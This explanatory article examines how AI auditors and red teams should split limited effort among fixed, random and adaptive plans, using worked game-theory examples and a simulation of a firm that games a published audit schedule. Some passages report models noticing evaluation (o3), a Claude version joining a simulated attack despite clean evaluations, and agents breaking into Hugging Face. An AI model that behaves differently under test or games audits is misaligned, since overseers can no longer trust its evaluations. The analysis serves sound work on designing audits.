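# Randomised versus fixed allocation of AI audit and red-team effort

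## What does an auditor with a fixed budget have to decide?

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company that develops it, to find out whether the system is as safe as the developer claims. Auditors can almost never examine everything. Suppose an auditor has one week with a new model and is worried about three risks: the model might help criminals break into computer networks, destroy users' files while working for them, or foster emotional dependence in people who talk to it every day. Examining any one of these thoroughly takes the whole week. The auditor could examine the most dangerous area, pick one at random, or choose based on the findings of earlier audits. Which method is best depends a good deal on who else can predict the auditor's choice and what they can do about it before the auditor arrives.

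### What an audit is and what it runs short of

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of a company's activities, records, technology and claims by a qualified party, which can then assure others that the claims are true or that the company meets applicable standards. The definition doesn't specify how much effort the auditor spends. A *red team* is a group that deliberately attacks a system, as a hostile outsider might, so that the developer can fix the flaws it exposes. This resembles penetration testing in computer security, where, according to Brundage and colleagues, testers look for unexpected failures and chain small weaknesses together instead of checking off requirements. Auditors and red teams both have to decide how to divide limited time, so "auditor" here can mean either.

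The most obvious shortage is expert time. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each assigned one researcher to a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, which suggests that a larger team could have found many more. Tests before a model's release are often even shorter. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's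 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Auditors can spend money on computing power to replace some of that time. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR and Redwood afterwards went through roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They spent six days on site instead of the planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they rated well below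 a human researcher's.

Access is scarce in a different way, because the developer controls it. When OpenAI admitted four outside assessors in November 2026, one of them, Apollo Research, agreed to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees the company had not approved beforehand, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. Even so, a developer that grants access item by item learns part of the auditor's plan before the work begins.

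The *budget* is the fixed number of examinations that the auditor can carry out. Some theoretical work, such as *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), caps only the expected number of audits, so a single draw may require more examinations than the average. An auditor with two employees and one week needs a limit that holds for every draw.

### Choosing items, and choosing how to choose

An *item* is anything the auditor can choose to examine. Items may be outputs, such as transcripts of an agent's work. There are usually far too many transcripts for people to read. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe one way to handle this, in which AI graders score many transcripts and humans inspect a smaller sample.

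Items may also be models, developers or reporting periods. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, the version of a model that its developer has saved for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the gravest risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, long before that version exists. Items may also be behaviours and areas of risk. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, consider an organisation that must divide its reviewers among coding, medicine and law. Errors may be frequent but minor in coding and rare but grave in medicine, so an hour of review does not reduce harm by the same amount in each area.

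Whatever the items are, the auditor can select them by a fixed plan, a random plan or an adaptive plan. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate all three with a regulated firm that reports a figure in each of twelve rounds:

- A *fixed plan* is a list of items that the auditor settles in advance without any lottery. In the simulation, the auditor checks every third round.
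- A *random plan* is a lottery over such lists. The simulated auditor draws four of the twelve rounds.
- An *adaptive plan* is a rule that picks the next item in the light of earlier findings. The simulated auditor starts with two scheduled checks and, once the reported figure departs from the truth by more than 0.04, checks every round after that.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) defines an adaptive plan as a function that takes everything observed so far and returns the next subgroup of cases to sample. The function can include a random choice, so a plan can be both adaptive and random.

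Burnat and Davidson's simulation separates how an auditor forms a plan from what the other side knows about it. An auditor can keep a fixed plan secret, or remove all surprise from a random one by publishing the result of the lottery early. Unannounced visits need not be random either. If an evaluator always arrives without notice in the last week before a release, any developer can work out the schedule.

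In a random plan, the *odds* are the probabilities p<sub>i</sub> that the auditor examines each item i, and the *draw* is the list of items the lottery selects. If the auditor always uses the whole budget, the odds add up to the number of examinations it allows, so with a budget of five examinations they add up to 5.

An auditor can examine the right item and still miss the problem. The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that an examination finds a problem that is there, so a failure in item i comes to light with probability p<sub>i</sub> × d. The value of d can be well below 1. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite a version of Claude that had a strong propensity to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face, although Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations had detected no severe misalignment in it. Running several checks on the same item raises d. If two checks catch a problem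 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 and their misses are independent, together they catch it with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7.

### Where failures come from

Some failures are accidents. Nobody places them where an auditor would miss them, so the auditor's plans don't change where they are likely to occur. For example, a misconfiguration gave live internet access to machines on which Anthropic tested its models' hacking skills, and models that should have been contained compromised the production systems of three organisations.

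A developer can cause another kind of failure by doing less safety work where it expects no test, even if it intends no harm. Safety work costs money and delays releases, so a manager who knows that the auditor will test for cyber misuse has a reason to assign the best engineers to preventing it. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models this with an auditor that commits to an allocation of follow-up work across harm statistics and a developer that observes the allocation, then shifts its own mitigation effort in response.

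Outside attackers also look for the areas that get the least checking. One target is the preference data that developers use to train models, which records people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of such data meaningfully changed a model's outputs. An attacker who knows which annotators the developer rechecks can corrupt the data through the others.

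The last source is the model itself, when it behaves differently under test. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that during one stretch of training of OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. A model may mention a test without acting on it, but one that can recognise a test could pass it and behave differently elsewhere. It would not need to know the auditor's plan, because the clues are in the test. Choosing areas of risk by lottery does not remove those clues; the tests would also need to resemble ordinary use.

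A *strategic adversary* is a developer, outside attacker or AI model that chooses where to fail or cheat based on what it expects the auditor to examine. The term does not imply malice, so it includes the cost-saving manager.

### Two reasons to draw lots, and two aims

Choosing checks by lottery makes an auditor hard for a strategic adversary to predict. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a system for supervising personal AI agents, randomises its checks for this reason. An agent that knows which claims the auditor will check still has to get those claims right, but the audit loses its influence over everything else. The paper therefore overstates the case when it asserts that predictable audits are "equivalent to no audit" for an agent that games them.

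Random sampling also lets an auditor estimate how common a failure is, which is useful even when no one is trying to evade the audit. If an auditor draws 400 transcripts from 100,000, each with an equal chance of selection, and finds 8 bad ones, the auditor can estimate that 2 per cent of the whole collection is bad and calculate a margin of error. An auditor who reads the 400 most suspicious transcripts will probably find more bad ones, but cannot tell from them how common bad transcripts are in the whole collection.

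An auditor who selects items at random for estimation must give every item they want to draw conclusions about a known, non-zero chance of selection. The selection need not be secret if the transcripts are already in a log that nobody can alter. If the purpose is to surprise an adversary, the auditor must keep the selection hidden until the adversary has acted, and may also want to weight the odds heavily towards the dangerous areas.

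Auditors also differ in whether they aim to find existing failures, so that someone can repair them, or to deter failures before they occur. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who anticipate independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier, though they do not present this as a measured effect. Deterrence works only on those who can respond to the risk of being caught, and only when that risk reaches the *deterrence threshold*, the lowest level at which breaking the rule is no longer worthwhile. Deterrence also makes the number of violations found an unreliable measure of an auditor's success, since a programme that finds none may have deterred them all or looked in the wrong places.

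### Matching pennies

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and one of its simplest games is structured like an inspection. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even keeps both pennies if they match, and Odd keeps both if they differ. Each cell below gives Even's gain first and Odd's second.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
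|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Even shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Even plays the auditor, who wants to look where the failure is, while Odd wants the failure to be somewhere else. "Always heads" is a *pure strategy*, the counterpart of a fixed plan. Once Odd notices it, Odd shows tails and wins every round. A *mixed strategy* is a lottery over pure strategies, the counterpart of a random plan. Suppose Even shows heads with probability q. Odd then gains an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 pennies per round by showing tails, and 1 − 2q by showing heads. At q = 0.6, showing tails earns Odd an average of 0.2 pennies per round. Odd's average gain is zero either way only at q = ½. Even can then let Odd know the exact value of q, as long as Odd doesn't know which side Even will show in a given round.

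When both players choose heads half the time, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium in this game, because the losing player would gain by switching.

If Even wins 7 instead of 1 when both players show heads, and Odd's payoffs stay the same, the new equilibrium still has Even showing heads half the time, although heads can now win more. Any other frequency would give Odd a pattern to exploit. Odd, however, now shows heads in only one round in five. In such a game, the auditor's equilibrium probabilities depend on what the adversary stands to gain, which the auditor may know only roughly.

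Players in matching pennies move simultaneously, but auditors often move first, by signing a contract or publishing a protocol. *Commitment* means that the auditor binds itself to a plan or to odds before the adversary acts, and that the adversary believes it will follow through. In a *Stackelberg game*, one side commits first and the other responds to what it has seen. In the version that Kim and colleagues apply to AI oversight, a defender commits to a possibly random allocation of its resources, and an attacker observes the strategy and picks one target. They concede that real adversaries rarely see the whole strategy, but defend the assumption as cautious because a plan that withstands partial leaks should also hold up when less leaks out.

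### The three-area example

Suppose the auditor with one week can make only one examination, in area A (break-ins), B (destroyed files) or C (emotional dependence). An undetected failure does harm of 10 in A, 6 in B and 4 in C, in arbitrary units. With d = 1, an examination always finds a failure in the area it covers and prevents the harm. The known harms and perfect detection are both simplifications. Kim and colleagues count calibrating such values, especially for rare and extreme harms, among the main technical difficulties of their approach.

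If the auditor examines area i with probability p<sub>i</sub>, the expected harm from a failure there is h<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>), where h<sub>i</sub> is 10, 6 or 4. The three probabilities add up to 1, so raising p<sub>A</sub> means lowering p<sub>B</sub>, p<sub>C</sub> or both. An adversary that knows these probabilities and wants to do the most harm puts its one failure where h<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>) is largest. The auditor has to choose p<sub>A</sub>, p<sub>B</sub> and p<sub>C</sub> to make this largest value as small as possible.

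## Why can a random plan beat the best fixed plan?

An adversary who knows a fixed plan knows which areas the auditor won't examine. A random plan can give every area some chance of being examined, even though the auditor still examines only one. In the three-area example, well-chosen odds cut the expected harm from 6 to 3.87, provided the adversary knows the odds but not which area was drawn.

### Solving the three-area example

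If the auditor always examines A, the adversary puts the failure in B and does harm of 6. If the auditor always examines B or C, the adversary puts it in A and does harm of 10. The best fixed plan is therefore to always examine A, with a loss of 6.

Suppose the auditor instead gives each area a one-in-three chance of being examined. A failure in A then escapes detection two times in three, for an expected harm of 10 × ⅔ = 6.67. This is worse than always examining A, because the auditor spends two-thirds of its effort on B and C, where failures do less harm, and the adversary exploits the thin coverage of A.

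The auditor does better by moving some probability back to A, but only up to a point. At odds of 80 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B, the expected harm is 2 in A and 4.8 in B, so the adversary chooses B and the auditor would gain by shifting some effort there. Such shifts stop paying when all three areas offer the adversary the same expected harm. Call this common value L:

10(1 − p<sub>A</sub>) = 6(1 − p<sub>B</sub>) = 4(1 − p<sub>C</sub>) = L

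Solving each part for its probability gives

p<sub>A</sub> = 1 − L/10, p<sub>B</sub> = 1 − L/6, p<sub>C</sub> = 1 − L/4.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so

3 − L(1/10 + 1/6 + 1/4) = 1.

The sum in brackets is 31/60, so L = 2 × 60/31 = 120/31, or about 3.87. Putting L into the three formulas gives p<sub>A</sub> = 19/31, p<sub>B</sub> = 11/31 and p<sub>C</sub> = 1/31.

No other odds can do better. To bring the expected harm below 3.87 in every area, the auditor would have to raise all three probabilities, which already add up to 1.

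| Plan | Odds for A, B, C | Adversary chooses | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100%, 0%, 0% | B | 6 |
| Equal odds | 33.3% each | A | 6.67 |
| Odds in proportion to harm | 50%, 30%, 20% | A | 5 |
| Best odds | 61.3%, 35.5%, 3.2% | any area | 3.87 |

Randomising helps here only if the auditor weights the odds. Odds proportional to harm, which many people would try first, still give A too little attention. The odds don't have to be exact, though. Rounding the best ones to 60, 35 and 5 per cent raises the loss only to 4. Ignoring C also adds little to the loss, because the adversary can never cause a harm of more than 4 there.

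The 3.87 is an average over many draws. In a single audit, an adversary who chooses A either fails or, with a probability of 38.7 per cent, does the full harm of 10. Under the fixed plan, the adversary always does harm of 6. An auditor who regards a harm of 10 as intolerable might therefore reasonably keep the fixed plan. In the model, that auditor should value A at more than 10, which would raise the best probability of auditing A.

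### Weak tests

These results assume that testing an area always finds a failure there. If a test finds the failure only with probability d, the expected harm from a failure in area i becomes h<sub>i</sub>(1 − d × p<sub>i</sub>).

Take d = 0.5. If the auditor always examines A, a failure there still does expected harm of 5, while B remains open to harm of 6. The adversary chooses B, and the fixed plan loses 6 as before. To find the best odds, set the expected harms in A and B equal and leave C out for the moment, so that p<sub>B</sub> = 1 − p<sub>A</sub>:

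10(1 − 0.5p<sub>A</sub>) = 6(1 − 0.5(1 − p<sub>A</sub>))

The left side is 10 − 5p<sub>A</sub> and the right side is 3 + 3p<sub>A</sub>, so p<sub>A</sub> = 7/8. The best probabilities are 87.5 per cent for A, 12.5 per cent for B and zero for C, which give an expected harm of 5.63. Leaving C out was correct because an adversary can cause a harm of only 4 there, even if the auditor never checks it.

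Halving d cuts the random plan's advantage from 2.13 to 0.38. With a weak test, the auditor needs nearly all the available effort to make A less attractive than B, and has little left to spread. At d = 0.4 the advantage disappears. Even if the auditor always examines A, the expected harm there is 6, the same as in an unexamined B. At this d or any lower one, the best "lottery" therefore examines A every time.

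Better tests also help more when the auditor randomises. Raising d from 0.5 to 1 lowers the loss under the best odds from 5.63 to 3.87, but it doesn't change the loss for an auditor who always examines A, because the adversary is in B and is never tested.

Audit theory often leaves this complication out. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* derives optimal policies for its own setting, but lists noisy or partial verification among its unsolved extensions. In AI audits, a test can easily miss a dangerous behaviour, so an auditor should estimate d at least roughly before deciding how much to randomise.

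### The deterrence threshold

The adversary in the three-area example always causes a failure somewhere. A developer can also decide to comply.

Suppose that a developer gains g by breaking a rule if nobody catches it, and loses F if the auditor does. The gain might be the cost of safety work it skipped, and the loss might combine a fine, a delayed release and damage to its reputation. Complying brings neither. If the auditor examines the developer with probability p, the developer's chance of being caught is pd, and its expected gain from breaking the rule is

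(1 − pd)g − pdF.

The developer complies when this is zero or less. Rearranging gives

pd ≥ g/(g + F),

and the right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. With g = 1 and F = 4 it is 1/5, so a 20 per cent chance of being caught is enough.

Suppose an auditor with perfect tests oversees ten such developers and can carry out only two audits. If it publishes a fixed list of two names, those two developers comply because an audit would certainly catch them. The other eight know they won't be audited and break the rule. If the auditor instead draws two of the ten at random after they have acted, each faces a 20 per cent chance of an audit. The expected gain from breaking the rule is then 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. If developers comply when indifferent, the random draw deters all ten with the same number of audits that deterred two under the fixed list.

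This result depends on a tie between complying and violating, which a slightly larger penalty breaks. At F = 4.1 the threshold falls to 19.6 per cent, and all ten developers strictly prefer to comply. The result also depends on d. If the tests find only half of all violations, the chance of being caught falls to 10 per cent, and the penalty must rise to 9 to keep the developers compliant. Without that increase the random draw deters none of them, which is the risk of spreading a small budget over many developers.

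The more a developer stands to gain from a violation, the higher the chance of an audit must be to deter it. If one of the ten stood to gain 4 instead of 1, its threshold would be 4/(4 + 4), or 50 per cent, while the other nine would still need 20 per cent each. These probabilities add up to 2.3, so two audits would no longer be enough to deter everyone. The auditor could find money for more audits, raise the penalty or leave undeterred the developers whose violations matter least.

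### The general game

The three-area example is a *Stackelberg security game*, in which the attacker sees the defender's odds of covering each target before picking one to attack. In the standard version that Kim and colleagues set out, the payoffs to the defender and the attacker depend on which target is attacked and whether it is covered. Coverage never makes the defender worse off or the attacker better off.

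In the three-area example, an uncovered failure in A is worth −10 to the auditor and +10 to the adversary, and a covered failure is worth nothing to either. The two payoffs always add up to zero, so the game is *zero-sum*. A weaker test changes only the covered payoffs. With d = 0.5, a covered failure in A is worth −5 to the auditor and +5 to the adversary.

The game is different if the manager only wants to cut costs. Suppose the manager saves 6 by neglecting B and 3 by neglecting either A or C if the auditor doesn't notice, and neither saves nor loses anything if the auditor does. The auditor examines A with a probability of 22 per cent, B with 61 per cent and C with 17 per cent. The manager's expected saving is then 3 × 0.83 = 2.49 from neglecting C and 2.34 from neglecting A or B. The manager therefore neglects C, and the expected harm is 4 × 0.83 = 3.32. As in matching pennies, the best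 odds depend on what the other side stands to gain, so the auditor examines B most often even though A is the most dangerous area.

The auditor can find the best odds by solving a separate problem for each target. For target A, it considers only the odds that would make A the adversary's best choice and finds the ones that minimise the harm. It then does the same for B and C and keeps the best of the three answers. Once the auditor knows the payoffs, each problem is a linear programme, a type of optimisation that computers solve quickly.

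Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, adapted this model to auditing. Their example is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without good reason. The hospital chooses both the odds of checking each record access and a punishment rate x, between 0 and 1. If U<sup>a</sup> and U<sup>u</sup> are an employee's payoffs from an audited and an unaudited violation, before any punishment, the expected payoff from a violation is

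p(U<sup>a</sup> − x) + (1 − p)U<sup>u</sup>.

Setting U<sup>a</sup> to 0 and U<sup>u</sup> to g, and replacing F with x, gives the developer's calculation above with d = 1. The model can also include an empty target, with no gain or punishment, to represent an employee's decision not to break the rules.

In this model, setting a punishment of x lowers the hospital's payoff by ax, where a is a constant, whether or not it catches anyone, because severe penalties create a fearful workplace. Without this loss, the auditor could always raise the penalty and audit less. The auditor must instead balance punishment against auditing, which is a harder problem to solve because the probability of an audit is multiplied by the punishment. Blocki and colleagues show that a simple search for the best punishment can fail, since results may get worse and then better again as x rises. Their algorithm comes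 as close to the best solution as the user wants in a reasonable time.

At the best solution, except in some extreme cases, each target that the adversary does not choose is either exactly as attractive to the adversary as the chosen target, or one that the auditor never examines. In the three-area example, all three areas are equally attractive when tests are perfect, and the auditor never examines C when d = 0.5.

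Blocki and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the odds, either from watching the auditor or because the auditor publishes them. They compare this assumption to the computer security principle that a system should be safe even if everyone knows how it works. They also note that committing to odds in advance can give the auditor a better result than a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, such as the three-area example, the two results are the same.

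An auditor with more than one examination has to choose sets of areas in a way that matches the intended probability for each area. In the three-area example, with two examinations and perfect tests, the best probabilities are 25/31 for A, 21/31 for B and 16/31 for C. They reduce the expected harm to 1.94, compared with 4 for the best fixed pair. Tossing a separate weighted coin for each area would sometimes select all three and sometimes none. The auditor should instead draw a pair: A and B with probability 15/31, A and C with 10/31, and B and C with 6/31. This gives each area its intended probability and always selects exactly two areas.

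Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*, show how to do this when each auditor can examine only certain targets, as when a manager audits only direct reports. Suppose an engineer can examine A or B and a psychologist can examine only C. The psychologist should always examine C, and the engineer should examine A with probability 62.5 per cent and B with probability 37.5 per cent. The expected harm is 3.75, almost twice the harm expected with two generalists. Many audit teams have members with different skills, so a mix of fixed and random assignments is likely to suit them.

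### Airports, flights and ports

US security agencies were using such games long before anyone proposed them for AI. In 2007 police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program that randomises the location and timing of checkpoints and patrols. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on passenger flights, followed in 2009 with IRIS. *IRIS* (Tambe, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2011) models the marshals as committing to a schedule of flights and terrorists as responding to it. The Coast Guard has used PROTECT to randomise its patrols in the port of Boston since 2011.

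Kim and colleagues write that these games have saved the US government over $100 million. Milind Tambe, one of the four authors, also helped to develop IRIS. The detailed figures come from the National Center for Risk and Economic Analysis of Threats and Emergencies (CREATE), a centre at the University of Southern California that the Department of Homeland Security funds. von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, give these estimates:

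| Program | User | Cost | Median net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | Federal Air Marshal Service | $1.75 million | $529.8 million |
| PROTECT | Coast Guard | $0.71 million | $35.5 million |
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police | $1.06 million | $29.0 million |

CREATE had a stake in its evaluation of ARMOR, which its own fact sheet describes as "CREATE-developed" (CREATE, 2025). Von Winterfeldt and colleagues report favourable peer reviews of their analyses, but say that estimating the benefits was the most challenging part of the work.

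The ARMOR figure is the easiest to check. Maya (2019) reports in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)* that the airport needed four teams for its checkpoints and patrols before ARMOR and two afterwards. That saved about $3 million a year in pay, including overtime. Extra seizures of drugs and weapons added $145,000 a year. Over ten years the benefits came to $31.8 million, about 95 per cent of it from pay. The calculation assumes that two teams with a random schedule provide the same security as four teams without one. The theory makes this plausible, but the estimate does not test it by counting attacks prevented.

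The PROTECT figure measures the value of reduced vulnerability rather than lower spending, and Maya notes that four of the ten years it covers were still in the future. ARMOR and PROTECT together account for about $64 million, so a total above $100 million must include a contribution from IRIS.

Kim and colleagues cite two studies for their total. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2020) estimates a median net benefit of about $385 million (range $54 million to $877 million) for ten research products, including tools for detecting explosives and predicting floods. Maya lists what appear to be the same ten products, and a flood model alone accounts for $256 million. Most of that study's total is therefore unrelated to security games.

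*Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020) is more relevant because it examines the airport patrols and the air marshals. It finds large net benefits for both, but these findings depend on an assumption of rationality, and it reports large uncertainties about how much the programs reduced risk.

Evidence from outside the group that built the programs gives less support to the largest claim. GAO (2017), the US government's audit office, reported that the agency responsible for the air marshals had no data on their effectiveness. The service cost about $800 million a year, and officials described deterring attacks as one of its main contributions. Stewart and Mueller, in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, treated the marshals' value as an open question and examined a policy that would cut the service's funding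 by 75 per cent and spend some of the savings on cockpit barriers and armed pilots. We can't say precisely what a better schedule for the marshals is worth without knowing how much security they provide.

The deployments show that police and security agencies can follow randomised schedules for years, and the ARMOR estimate of the staff costs that one airport avoided is reasonable. The evidence that the schedules deterred anyone is much weaker.

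### Applying the games to AI evaluation

Kim and colleagues propose using security games at three stages of an AI system's life. During training, an auditor would use them to decide which human feedback to recheck for tampering. Before release, an evaluator would use them to divide its reviewers among areas of risk. After release, a company would use them to decide which of several models should handle which tasks, on the assumption that failures are most likely where protection is weakest.

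The proposal for evaluation is closest to the three-area example. The auditing organisation is the defender, and its reviewers may be human experts or weaker AI models. The game sets the odds of a reviewer working on each area, and reviewers then use ordinary red-team methods in the area they draw. Kim and colleagues also want auditors to repeat this after release. The adversary can be a real attacker or can represent uncertainty about where failures will occur. In the second case, using the game is a precaution. The best odds keep expected harm to at most 3.87 wherever the failure is, but this caution can waste effort when failures are accidents.

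The paper is a short proposal without experiments, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge its gaps. There is no common method for comparing the mistakes of human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests, so an auditor would struggle to supply a value of d for each. Auditors also have few records of real attacks to show how attackers choose their targets. Kim and colleagues add that security games assume a very strong adversary, and that weaker, more realistic ones deserve study.

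The most serious difficulty is estimating the payoffs. At an airport the targets are known and separate, and experts can at least rank the damage from an attack on each. An AI model's possible tasks have no clear limits, and its failures may be subtle, delayed or visible only when several models interact. For training data, Kim and colleagues want to estimate how much each piece of feedback changes the model's behaviour, which is hard when the data are noisy and annotators may be colluding. The payoffs can also change quickly when people start using a model in new ways.

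Errors in the estimated payoffs can cancel out the benefit of weighting the odds. Suppose that a failure in area C, emotional dependence, would do harm of 8, but the auditor believes it would do harm of 4 and so examines A, B and C with odds of 61.3, 35.5 and 3.2 per cent. An adversary who knows the true harm puts the failure in C, where it escapes 30 times in 31, and the expected harm is 7.74. Equal odds would have limited the expected harm to 6.67, and the correct odds would have limited it to 5.11. Always examining A would have been the worst choice, with an expected harm of 8.

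An auditor who is unsure of the harms should therefore not rely on a 3 per cent chance of examination to protect an area. It would be safer to calculate the odds of examination for several plausible sets of harms and choose odds that do tolerably well in all of them. Here that means examining C more often, although this plan does somewhat worse if the original estimate is right.

### More than one failure

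In the standard game, the attacker chooses one target. This assumption fits a terrorist with one bomb better than a developer that neglects safety in general, or a model whose training produced the same bad behaviour in many areas. Blocki and colleagues (2013) mention attackers that choose several targets, but only as an extension that would raise difficult computational problems.

The assumption matters a great deal in the three-area example. Suppose that harms from separate failures add up, and that finding one failure prevents only the harm in that area. With perfect tests and one examination, the expected total harm is:

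| Number of failures | Always A | Equal odds | Best odds for one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 6.67 | 3.87 |
| Two | 10 | 10.67 | 7.74 |
| Three | 10 | 13.33 | 11.61 |

The weighted lottery still beats the fixed plan when there are two failures, but loses to it when there are three. The adversary then no longer has to choose where to fail, so unpredictability doesn't help, and the auditor should examine A to prevent the largest harm. A developer that cuts corners everywhere is closer to this case than to the usual one in security games.

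This result can reverse if one failure is enough to stop a release until the developer has checked everything. An adversary who fails in all three areas then always loses, because any examination finds a failure. Against the weighted odds, its best choice is to fail in only B and C, which succeeds if the auditor draws A. The expected harm is 10 × 19/31 = 6.13, compared with 10 every time against the fixed plan. An auditor who can halt a release over one finding therefore has more reason to randomise than one who can only ask for individual repairs.

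Failures can also come from combinations of areas. An AI agent might handle files safely and browse the internet safely but still leak a private document when it does both. Kim and colleagues say they do not know how to represent such combined weaknesses as targets. An auditor could list each combination as a separate item with its own harm, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of areas. Each one added also leaves less of the small budget for the others.

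## What changes when the adversary cannot observe the auditor's choices?

The best odds for the three-area example hold the expected harm to 3.87 if the adversary knows the odds but not the draw. Real adversaries may know more or less than that. Burnat and Davidson distinguish three situations:

- The auditor's schedule is public, so the adversary knows exactly which items the auditor will examine.
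- The odds are public, but the auditor keeps the draw private.
- The auditor discloses neither, and may change the plan along the way.

Hiding the outcome of the random draw usually matters much more than hiding the odds. In the three-area example, an auditor who already hides the draw gains nothing by also hiding the odds.

### A lottery with a published result

Suppose the auditor picks an area at random, using the best odds, and announces the result before the adversary acts. If the draw is A, which happens 19 times in 31, the adversary puts the failure in B and causes harm of 6. If the draw is B or C, the adversary chooses A and causes harm of 10. The average harm is 6 × 19/31 + 10 × 12/31 = 7.55, which is worse than the harm of 6 if the auditor always examined A.

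Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* why this holds in general. Committing to a set of probabilities is different from drawing a plan at random and then committing to that plan. If the adversary sees which plan was drawn, it faces a fixed plan, and the average result over several fixed plans can't be better than the result of the best one.

Burnat and Davidson's simulation shows how a firm can use a published schedule. The firm reports a fairness measure between 0 and 1 in each of twelve rounds, which represent six years of half-yearly reports by a large online platform. The true figure starts at 0.5 and wanders slightly. A report normally covers 1,000 people. When the auditor checks a round, it learns the true figure and flags the report if the gap between the reported and true figures is too large to be sampling noise. If the reported figure is 0.5, the auditor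 flags a gap above 0.031 for a report covering 1,000 people, or above 0.098 for one covering 100.

The firm follows one of five strategies. Under "Drift", it adds 0.05 to every report. Under "Delay", it reports the figure from two rounds earlier, and under "Cherry-pick", it reports the highest of five noisy estimates. Under "Attrition", it cuts the sample to 100 people and adds 0.05 whenever the true figure falls below 0.40. Under "OffAuditDrift", it reads the schedule, reports honestly in the rounds the auditor will check and adds 0.05 in the others.

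The simulation includes the three auditor policies described earlier (every third round, four rounds by lottery, and escalation after a suspicious gap), plus a single check in round 5 and a version of the every-third-round policy that also flags any report covering fewer than 500 people. The table gives the average round in which the auditor first detects a problem, with rounds numbered from 0 to 11. Harm is the number of people covered times the gap, summed over the unchecked rounds.

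| Auditor's policy | Drift: first detected | Drift: harm | OffAuditDrift: first detected | OffAuditDrift: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 5.0 | 550 | never | 550 |
| Every third round | 2.0 | 400 | never | 400 |
| Four rounds by lottery, result known | 1.3 | 400 | never | 400 |
| Every third round, minimum sample | 2.0 | 400 | never | 400 |
| Escalation | 4.0 | 200 | never | 500 |

All five policies catch the firm that always inflates its figures but miss the one that reads the schedule. Escalation loses the most effectiveness from this change. It allows the least harm of the five against Drift, but against OffAuditDrift the auditor finds honest figures at both scheduled checks, so it never becomes suspicious and leaves ten rounds unchecked.

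Under the other four policies, reading the schedule doesn't increase the harm, because nothing happens in the simulation after a detection. In practice, a firm that read the schedule would also avoid any fine or correction that follows a detection. The lottery's apparent lead over the every-third-round policy against Drift (1.3 rounds to 2.0) means little, because the every-third-round policy happens to start in round 2 and Burnat and Davidson calculate that a lottery should take 1.6 rounds on average.

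The lottery fails against OffAuditDrift because the firm knows the lottery's *seed*, the number a computer uses to generate the draw, and can reproduce the draw from it. Burnat and Davidson so avoid calling the lottery a surprise audit, and they describe the result as a worst-case bound. They expect that a private draw would end the firm's guarantee of a clean record, but they didn't simulate one.

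A short calculation suggests that the difference would be large. The auditor can choose four rounds out of twelve in 495 ways, and a firm that inflates eight reports without knowing the draw escapes only if the auditor picks the other four rounds, a 1 in 495 chance. The chance of escape is 25 per cent with three inflated reports and 67 per cent with one. A private draw would therefore make the behaviour in the table almost impossible to get away with, though it would not stop every firm from inflating a single report.

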